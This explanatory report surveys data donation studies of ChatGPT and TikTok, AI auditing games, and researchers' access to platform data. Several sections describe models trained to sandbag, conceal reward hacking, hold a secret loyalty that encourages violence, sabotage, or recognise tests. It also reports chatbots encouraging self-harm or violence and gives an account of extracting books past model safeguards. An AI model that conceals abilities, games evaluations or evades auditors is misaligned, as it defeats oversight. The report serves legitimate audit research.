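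| | WildChat users | ChatGPT donors |
|---|---|---|
| Total conversations | 125,495 | 138,231 |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Average period of activity | 333 days | 714 days |

The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the donated messages. ChatGPT described itself in human terms in 47.1% of its messages, and this became twice as common between December 2022 and January 2026. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about what to discuss next rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Longer conversations contain more chances to follow a suggestion, so this increase may exaggerate the change in people's behaviour.

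ChatGPT's exports also record when the system saves a "memory", a note about the user for later conversations. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,050 memories from 80 of the donors. It found that ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories without being asked, and that memories about 35% of the donors contained health information.

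The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some that users phrased differently. A few missed requests would not change the overall result. The donated data gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a company's stated policy with what its closed product did for real people.

### ChatGPT's health advice

Most tests of medical advice from chatbots use invented patients. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) instead uses 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), describes the donors as paid crowdworkers who are not representative of their countries' populations.

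The researchers found 15,555 conversations about health and used GPT-4o-mini to sort them by type of question. To check the sorting, one of them classified 100 messages without seeing the model's answers. They then calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The researcher and the model agreed on 82% of the messages, and chance alone would have produced 17% agreement. This gives a kappa of (0.82 − 0.17) ÷ (1 − 0.17), or 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

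Next, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. A conversation counted as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or less. Gemini first scored the answers using only the recent messages. If someone had revealed something relevant in earlier conversations, Gemini scored the answers again with a summary of the information ChatGPT could have had about them. For instance, advice about fasting that is safe for most adults might be unsafe for someone with an ulcer.

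| Country | High-risk, all health conversations | High-risk, users with relevant history, before adding it | The same conversations after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 36.5% | 51.1% |

Conversations about fitness changed most. They looked fairly safe until Gemini had information about the user's illnesses or injuries. In a sample of 128 high-risk conversations, common problems included wrong or harmful advice (61 conversations) and failure to refer the user to a professional (56).

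The risk rose across OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The scoring method may contribute to the rise because it counts only the worst answer in a conversation, so longer conversations have more chances of a low score. The researchers suggest that newer models may keep people talking for longer.

These are an AI judge's estimates of risk, and the researchers do not know whether anyone was harmed. One researcher read the 128 flagged conversations and found a specific problem in every one. This suggests that few of Gemini's flags were false alarms, but it does not show how many risky answers Gemini missed.

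### Conversations with people who became delusional

In 2025, news reports described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

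The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, or kinds of behaviour to look for. They then used Gemini to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match. To check the results, researchers classified 560 messages themselves. Their agreement with Gemini had a kappa of 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the researchers, though the two figures measure agreement in slightly different ways.

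| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| User messages that showed delusional thinking | 15.5% |
| Chatbot messages that claimed or implied sentience | 21.2% |
| Chatbot messages that gave the user or their ideas grand importance | 37.5% |
| User messages that expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm | 69 |
| How often the chatbot then discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help | 56.4% |
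| How often it then encouraged or helped with self-harm | 9.9% |
| User messages that expressed violent thoughts | 82 |
| How often the chatbot then discouraged violence | 16.7% |
| How often it then encouraged violence | 33.3% |

The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence: a third in its introduction and a chart, but 17% in the main text. The 17% figure is probably a mistake, because it matches the rate at which the chatbot *discouraged* violence.

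Automatic coding would have given misleading totals for the most serious messages. Gemini flagged 133 messages as containing violent thoughts, but two researchers read them all and confirmed only 82. On another code, for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, Gemini's agreement with the researchers was 0.08, barely better than chance.

When either side sent a message expressing romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as it did after other messages. Such messages may prolong a conversation, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send them.

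The percentages describe only these 19 people. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, and they had no comparison group of ordinary users, so they can't tell whether the chatbots flattered these people more than others. A few very active users could dominate the totals, so for broad categories of behaviour the researchers averaged the rates across participants.

Written accounts can cover more people in less detail. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 reports to the Human Line Project, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Pairs of clinicians identified delusions in 102 reports. In 50 of those, they judged that the chatbot had supported the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide.

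Without the conversations, the clinicians could not verify what the chatbot had written. The chatbot may have supported a delusion even when the report did not mention it. The clinicians also struggled to agree on whether a brief account described a delusion (kappa 0.52). Both studies drew on the Human Line Project, so some people may appear in both.

Developers could use such evidence to design better tests. *DelusionEval* (2026), which presents a test of chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, argues that evaluations need long conversations like those vulnerable people typically have, because general collections of chat logs do not cover the subjects and emotional dynamics of those conversations.

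### Who donates?

People who donate their data are unusual, and each further request makes the group less typical. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) started with 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users from an earlier study. Of these, 767 had completed that study and donated their histories, and 425 of the 767 took part in the follow-up, about 15% of the original 2,884.

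Researchers often check how representative donors are by comparing them with people in a larger survey. In the study by Milli and colleagues, 53% of participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national election survey, and Democrats were also over-represented. The researchers therefore also reported results for separate groups. This helps account for known differences such as age, but not for unmeasured ones such as how much people worry about privacy.

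If researchers also survey the people who don't donate their data, they can check how donors differ from other users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, donated their conversations. Compared with participants who refused, donors were more likely to be single and to share personal information with the chatbot, and tended to have lower well-being. Analyzing only the donated chats could therefore make users seem unhappier than they are.

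To correct for this, the researchers used a Heckman selection model, which uses the survey to estimate how likely each person was to donate and then uses those estimates to adjust the chat results. The correction depends on assumptions about why people refuse, and it cannot account for people who never took the survey.

### Missing, copied and invented records

A company's export can have gaps that no single user would notice. Zannettou and colleagues found two by comparing 347 TikTok files. Likes were missing for the same two months in every file, which pointed to a fault at TikTok, and records of shared videos began only in July 2021. If TikTok had left out scattered videos from each file, the comparison would probably not have revealed it.

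The researchers could find details for only 83% of the videos people had watched, because the rest had been deleted or made private. If moderators remove harmful videos, a study of old viewing histories may undercount the ones people saw.

Some donors also tried to get paid twice. To catch them, Zannettou and colleagues compared every pair of viewing histories using Jaccard similarity:

similarity = entries that appear in both histories ÷ entries that appear in either

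Two histories with 100 entries each, 95 of them shared, have a similarity of 95 ÷ 105, or about 0.90. The researchers checked every pair above 0.2 by hand and found 31 copies, all with a similarity of at least 0.9. To detect invented histories, they tested whether the links led to real videos. In every donation, at least 70% of the links did, so they found no sign of invented histories. A donor who listed real videos they had never watched could still have passed.

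### Other people's data

A person can agree to share their own records, but those records often contain information about others, such as family members, that remains even if the account holder's name is removed. In Nigeria, for example, 11% of women's health conversations with ChatGPT concerned a child or other dependent, according to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella.

Researchers reduce this risk by collecting less. Zannettou and colleagues deleted private messages before upload, and the Character.AI donors could remove sensitive passages themselves. For *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of AI's environmental impact, participants ran a program that counted their ChatGPT queries and reported only the totals. This protects privacy well, but the researchers cannot check the records or use them to answer new questions.

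Anonymity can also make it impossible for donors to withdraw their data. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), the researchers kept no link between donors and their ChatGPT histories, so they could not delete a history if its donor later changed their mind. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details from their logs and decided not to release them in full, so other researchers can use their codes and software but can't repeat the whole analysis.

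### Why did the system do that?

A donated record may show that TikTok served a video after a user liked a similar one, but not whether the like was the reason. TikTok might have served it anyway because it was popular. Researchers deal with this by comparing the record with a baseline, such as a chronological feed or the feed of a bot that never likes anything.

ChatGPT's export records which model gave each answer, so researchers can use donated chats to compare models. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that newer models still looked riskier when they compared conversations by the same user. But people's questions may have changed along with the models, so the comparison does not prove that the new models caused the difference.

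Random assignment gives the clearest answer, but the results can still be skewed by who takes part. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 17,095 people installed the extension and only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. If one ranking algorithm drove away the people who disliked it most, the results from those who stayed would make it look better than it was. Researchers can check for this by comparing how many people, and what kinds of people, left each group.

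## What do auditors miss when they lack the weights of the deployed model?

Outsiders who can only query a closed frontier model can measure its behaviour only in the situations they test. They can miss behaviour that appears in other situations, and they may mistake a model that hides an ability for one that lacks it. Access to the weights helps with some of these problems, but in several experiments well-designed questioning found more than tools that read a model's activations. Outsiders can instead study an open-weight model, to which they have full access. This can suggest what to look for in the closed model, but not how much of it they will find.

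### The case against black-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that audits based only on queries have several weaknesses:

- Nobody can try every input. Auditors test the ones they expect to matter, and can overlook rare failures such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour.
- Auditors can't test the parts of a product separately. A refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it.
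- A developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers to those questions and leave the underlying fault in place.
- Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning.

An auditor who has the weights can calculate how a tiny change to any part of the input would alter the output. A program can use those calculations to search for an input that makes the model fail, whereas an auditor who can only query the model has to search by trial and error. Having the weights also lets an auditor fine-tune the model to see whether a dormant harmful ability emerges.

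Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests, none of which come with the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) emphasizes the advantages of black-box access more. Querying the real system shows how it behaves in practice and carries less risk for the company than deeper access. But the paper treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and leaves open when auditors need more, so the two papers are compatible.

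### Auditing games

Researchers can test such arguments with auditing games. They train a flaw into a model, then ask people who don't know what the flaw is to find it.

In Anthropic's 2025 game, the flaw was an objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting faults in the scoring. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not.

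The result only weakly supports Casper and colleagues. One team's failure could be bad luck, and the comparison can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

Later work at Anthropic suggests that auditors can sometimes work without the training data. Its researchers built natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into plain English. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, they report that AI agents with this tool outperformed the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes another Anthropic agent, which questions models in hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

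A team led by the UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A model sandbags if it hides its abilities during a test. In the final game, two of the five models did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the game's designers could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

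| Stage | What the auditors could do | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice game, easier models | Read transcripts and try different prompts | 40 person-hours | Mostly successful, but missed one sandbagging model |
| Final game, first phase | Also examine activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Final game, second phase | Also train the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

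Questioning failed in the final game because the designers had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. The auditors also used probes, small programs trained to recognise deception from a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also gave false alarms on double negatives.

Training worked best. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from a test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model on that test. It also improved some of the harmless models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That matters less if the auditor only wants to know how dangerous the model could be, because the score after training measures this whether or not the model was sandbagging.

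The game had only one team of auditors, and a model that sandbags for its own reasons might be harder to restore than one with a password. But concealment clearly makes an audit much harder. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

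### AuditBench

AuditBench compares auditing tools on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess it, and every combination together made 56 models.

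An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows some of the results.

| Tools | Do they need the weights? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri, an automated questioning program | No | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings for the model's reply | No | 51.6% |
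| Chat, plus many messages the model writes as if it were the user | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model wrote the varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs where raw text completion was available, the agent never used it.

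One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models that had weaker training against confessing.

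White-box tools helped with some models. On the group of models that was easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the raw-text tool reached 86.6%. The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence from the white-box tools. For example, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming in the model that faked solutions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for faked solutions. A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence.

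On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was only 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box access would therefore not have made audits of these models reliable, at least with this agent and these tools.

Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which keeps its own weights private, but they released the models and software so that others can check the results. A more important limitation is that they deliberately trained each behaviour into the models, and a fault that emerges gradually during ordinary training may be harder to find.

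*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with models that kept secrets, such as the user's gender. Writing the start of the model's reply, or having the model write as the user, revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. White-box tools helped less, partly because a model can refuse a question without using the secret internally.

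Their work also shows how a test can make white-box tools look more effective than they are. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained two of their three kinds of model without unrelated conversations. This left traces of the secret throughout the activations and made the tools unrealistically effective on one of those two kinds. The traces were weaker once the researchers mixed in ordinary conversations.

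Extra material doesn't always help an auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri a codebase or transcripts of the audited model's earlier behaviour. The transcripts didn't convincingly help, and the codebase sometimes made Petri worse at bringing out the behaviour it was looking for.

An auditor with only a chat window could not use the most successful tools in AuditBench. Those tools need control over the format of the conversation, which most popular APIs do not allow. A company could offer that control without handing over the weights.

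### Behaviour that questions did not reveal

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models behaved normally unless a user held extreme views that would benefit that politician, in which case they encouraged the user to act on those views, even violently.

In conversations designed to trigger the loyalty, it appeared about 70% of the time. If the results were independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in five such conversations would be 99.8% (1 − 0.3⁵). The difficulty was finding the right conversation. Lamerton and Roger tried five questioning techniques, and none detected anything unless the prompts named the politician. Even then, the highest detection rate was 17%.

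Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble. Its highest ratings picked out planted examples even when these made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they were more common. This is a reason to give auditors the data, but it does not show that the weights would have helped, because Lamerton and Roger did not test tools that read activations.

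Auditors can also be misled if a model recognises a test and behaves differently. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for signs of this. In some tests, the model's activations indicated that it was treating the conversation as an evaluation, although it never said so. Noqta (2026) reports this in about 16% of tests involving destructive coding tasks and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, akulakov gives a figure of about 29% of test sessions in *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*.

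Outsiders could not have made these measurements without the weights. The percentages alone don't show that the model behaved better because it recognised a test, but they give auditors reason to doubt that good behaviour in a test will continue in ordinary use.

### Can more queries make up for less access?

To measure this trade-off, Goyal and colleagues trained probes for three audit tasks and varied each probe's size, the number of queries it received and how much of the model it could access.

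The first task was to measure a fairness gap:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a hiring model recommended 60% of one group and 52% of another, the gap would be 8 percentage points. Auditors can calculate this gap from the outputs alone, so seeing inside the model reduced the error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10.

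The second task was to detect a company that secretly answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the final yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it had. It did better when also given the model's raw scores and internal layers, because these are harder to match to the wrong input.

The third task tested how well probes detect lies told by four open language models. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

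| What the probe received | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

A single layer of activations was slightly more useful than thirty times as many transcripts, and deeper layers added almost nothing on average. But these probes were tested on the same kind of lie they were trained on, and a real auditor usually won't know in advance what kind to expect. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 for familiar kinds of lie and only 0.67 for new ones.

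The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, so the exact figures do not apply to frontier models. But the reason outputs are enough to measure a fairness gap does not depend on model size.

### Why researchers use open models instead

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines what researchers do with model weights. It compares 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed weights (242 after removing duplicates) with 137 papers that used closed models.

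| Use of the model | Share of the papers that needed weights | Is it possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining its internals | 27% | To a very limited extent |
| Compressing it | 27% | No |
| Modifying it in other ways | 16% | No |
| Continuing its pre-training | 8% | No |
| Combining it with other models | 8% | No |
| Testing it on different hardware | 1% | No |

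Nearly all the closed-model papers used only prompting, and the reviewers had to search separately to find eight that used fine-tuning. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the reviewers' standard for comparison, accepted at most 512 megabytes of data and reported only a few training statistics.

The CSET team chose the papers in the table because the research required weights, so the percentages don't measure how often research in general requires them. Much of this work, such as compression, has little to do with auditing. The most relevant uses for auditors are fine-tuning and examining internals, which are also the uses that companies could most easily extend through their APIs.

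### Do findings on open models apply to closed ones?

Memorisation of books offers a direct check. Earlier research had shown that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues then tested four closed models, mainly on books that Llama had memorised, in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). The table shows how much of *Harry Potter* they extracted in their most successful set-ups.

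| Closed model | Share of the book obtained | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The open model was a good guide to what to test, since all four closed models reproduced some of the book, but how much they reproduced could not have been predicted from it. Most experiments with other books produced 10% or less of the text. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by risk.

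GPT-4.1 stopped complying after the first chapter, so researchers could not learn from queries whether the rest of the book was in its weights. With Llama, they could read the probability of every word and did not need the model to comply.

A company can also withdraw a closed model before anyone repeats a test on it. Ahmed and colleagues finished their experiments in mid-September 2025. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series in its app.

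Other findings have carried over less well between models. Emergent misalignment appeared in GPT-4o after training on insecure code, but the same training often had no such effect on open models. A finding from one open model may not apply to another either. Training with random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics scores but often did nothing for Llama's. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection test, full access raised the score by 0.21 for a Mistral model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma.

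### What an open stand-in lacks

An open model that researchers study in place of a closed product can differ from it in several ways:

- It is often smaller. Most of the open models in the CSET review had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Size does not always matter, and Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty appeared at nearly the same rate in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Some open models now have hundreds of billions, but the best still trail the closed frontier by months on many tests.
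- Its developers may have trained it differently. AuditBench suggests that this matters a great deal, because the average success rate was 51.3% or 22.2% depending on how the researchers had trained the same base model. Outsiders who don't know how a company trained its closed model can't tell which result is the better guide.
- It lacks the product's outer safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that these safeguards can hide how capable the underlying model is. An open model avoids that problem, but it can't show whether the closed product's safeguards work.
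- It lacks the product's tools and memory, such as ChatGPT's saved notes about its users. Researchers can connect an open model to tools of their own, but they can't reproduce a private system exactly.

Methods can be easier than findings to transfer from open models to closed ones. Researchers can test a questioning technique on an open model with a known flaw, then use it on a closed model if the API permits. Anthropic's conversational agent worked on test models and also brought out unplanned behaviours in Claude 4.

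### Which questions need the deployed model's weights?

One clear example from a black-box audit is enough to prove that a problem exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the problem does not exist. Weights are therefore most useful when auditors need to interpret a refusal, a low score or an absence of bad behaviour.

| Audit question | Access that could answer it |
|---|---|
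| Does the product treat two groups differently? | Enough queries to the product |
| Can users get copyrighted text out of it? | Queries can prove that they can, but not that they can't |
| Does the model contain text that it refuses to reproduce? | The deployed model's weights, or the probabilities it gives each word |
| Is the model more capable than its test scores suggest? | Permission to fine-tune the deployed model |
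| Does the model recognise tests without mentioning it? | The deployed model's activations |
| Has someone trained in a narrow secret loyalty? | The training data, or queries if auditors already have a strong lead |
| Can a certain kind of training cause a certain fault? | An open stand-in, ideally several from different developers |
| Does an auditing tool find faults that researchers know are there? | An open stand-in |

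Several of these answers require access to the deployed model's internals, but not a copy of its weights. The company could run the fine-tuning itself, or let auditors read activations on its own computers. Studying an open-weight model can't replace that access, because the auditor needs to know about the deployed model.

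## What has allowed or blocked independent audits?

Companies have blocked outside audits by closing researchers' accounts, threatening them with legal consequences and charging high prices for data. Audits done with a company's cooperation have also had problems, because the company decided what the researchers could see. Since 2023 EU law has given researchers a right to data from the largest platforms, and a Berlin court has enforced it against X. But by mid-September 2026 regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data. Researchers who test closed AI models have no comparable right and depend on each developer's terms of service.

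### Two projects that ended in conflict with Facebook

New York University's Ad Observatory studied political advertising on Facebook with a browser extension that volunteers installed to record the advertisements they saw. On 3 August 2021 Facebook announced that it had disabled the researchers' accounts. It accused them of using "unauthorized means to access and collect data", according to Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021).

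Facebook gave privacy as its reason, saying it had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order" (quoted in Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Letter to Facebook re NYU Ad Observatory*, 2021). The order came from a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which tightened it after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of Facebook users' data.

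Facebook soon corrected this explanation. It told *Wired* that the researchers had broken Facebook's own privacy rules, which it had written in response to the order, rather than the order itself (ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*). The FTC still objected to the original statement. Samuel Levine, acting director of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed Facebook to make exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest".

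Levine wrote that the FTC had no role in resolving individual disputes between Facebook and others, and the letter did not settle whether the extension was safe. Mozilla, however, had reviewed the extension's code before recommending it to Firefox users, and reported that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends.

Facebook had already objected to a similar project in Europe. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and campaign group, began studying Instagram in March 2020 with an extension that about 1,500 volunteers installed. It concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians probably reached more people if their pictures contained no text. Facebook denied both claims.

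In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that it was breaking a rule against automated data collection. Facebook also argued that the extension violated European data-protection law, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures of people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival, and pointed to its published code. Deleting the data was a reasonable safeguard, but outsiders could not check that the server was running the published code.

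Facebook mentioned a "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the matter, which the group took as a threat to sue. Facebook denied threatening to sue in a statement to the Daily Caller News Foundation. AlgorithmWatch ended the project on 13 July 2021 because it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. No court considered either side's argument.

### Code for free, data for $500,000

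Twitter gave academics free access to its data through an API until 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Musk justified ending Twitter's free access by claiming that scammers and people trying to manipulate opinion were abusing it.

The new prices came at about the same time as the first release of the recommender's code. Messing put the cost of the data researchers needed at $500,000 a year. Anyone could now read the formula that ranked posts, but few universities could afford to collect enough posts to study its effects. X later sold a cheaper "Pro" tier, but it still cost $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year.

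### Meta's 2020 election studies

For the 2020 US presidential election, Meta invited outside academics to design experiments on Facebook and Instagram with its own researchers. Meta paid for the project but did not pay the academics, who had the final say over what the papers concluded. Meta employees handled the raw data.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months and left others with the usual algorithm. Their paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, reported that people with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change measurably.

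Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy in *Independence by permission* (2023) but did not recommend the arrangement as a model. The academics relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed, so they could not know what other questions they might have asked. When a company's cooperation is voluntary, it can also refuse the next study.

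A later dispute showed why such knowledge matters. Around the election, Meta made emergency changes to its feed to limit false claims of voter fraud, and these changes overlapped with the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues found in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the changes reduced the misinformation seen by the comparison group, which had the algorithmic feed. Readers could therefore have concluded that Facebook's normal algorithm limits misinformation better than a chronological feed does, even though the experiment had partly tested a temporary version.

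Guess and colleagues stood by their results. Their paper had warned that the findings might differ outside a polarised election campaign or with a different ranking system. Their comparison is defensible because both groups used Facebook during the same weeks, but it does not show how the algorithm behaves in an ordinary month.

### Half the users were missing

Companies can also give researchers faulty data by accident. Since 2020 Facebook had supplied academics with a large dataset on how people interacted with links, through a partnership called Social Science One. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the dataset with a report Facebook had just published on its most widely viewed content and found that the numbers did not match.

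Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users. It included only those whose activity clearly showed their political leanings, so studies of Americans' exposure to news had relied on an unusually political group. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

Giglietto could detect the fault only because Facebook had released a second set of figures. The dataset looked complete on its own, and academics could not see the records behind it. A fault in Facebook's public archive of political advertisements was easier to spot. According to AlgorithmWatch, almost half of the British advertisements disappeared from the archive a few days before the 2019 general election.

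### Two legal routes to data in the EU

For very large platforms and search engines, the EU's Digital Services Act replaces some of this dependence on goodwill with a legal duty. Article 40 sets out two routes:

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Available since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Examples | Posts that any visitor can see | Records of what users saw, moderation records |
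| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| Must the researcher belong to a research organisation? | No | Yes |
| Must the researcher be in the EU? | No | No |

*Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives examples of non-public data. To use either access route, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and request only what they need to study "systemic risks" such as threats to elections or public health.

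A request for non-public data has four main stages:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in the platform's home country or to one in their own, which passes the application on with an opinion.
2. The home-country regulator checks the researcher and the project against seven conditions. For most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative.
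4. The regulator makes a final decision and the platform provides access. The regulator can end that access later if the researcher stops meeting the conditions, as Mondaq notes.

The second stage has proved difficult. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's application for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, for public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably deliver and for non-public material such as reported videos and internal moderation guidelines.

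The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions: proof of the team's status, independence, data security, justification of the data requested, and plans for publishing the results. The regulator evidently accepted that the subject was a systemic risk, so the value of the research was not the reason for the refusal.

Some of the failures involved paperwork. The team members all worked at Dutch universities, but they submitted proof of this in a language the Irish authority does not officially use. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to govern the case, but the regulator's opinion was not binding and Irish law applied. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for applying before the regulators had issued guidance. They now advise researchers to treat a request as a legal procedure and to involve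 their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

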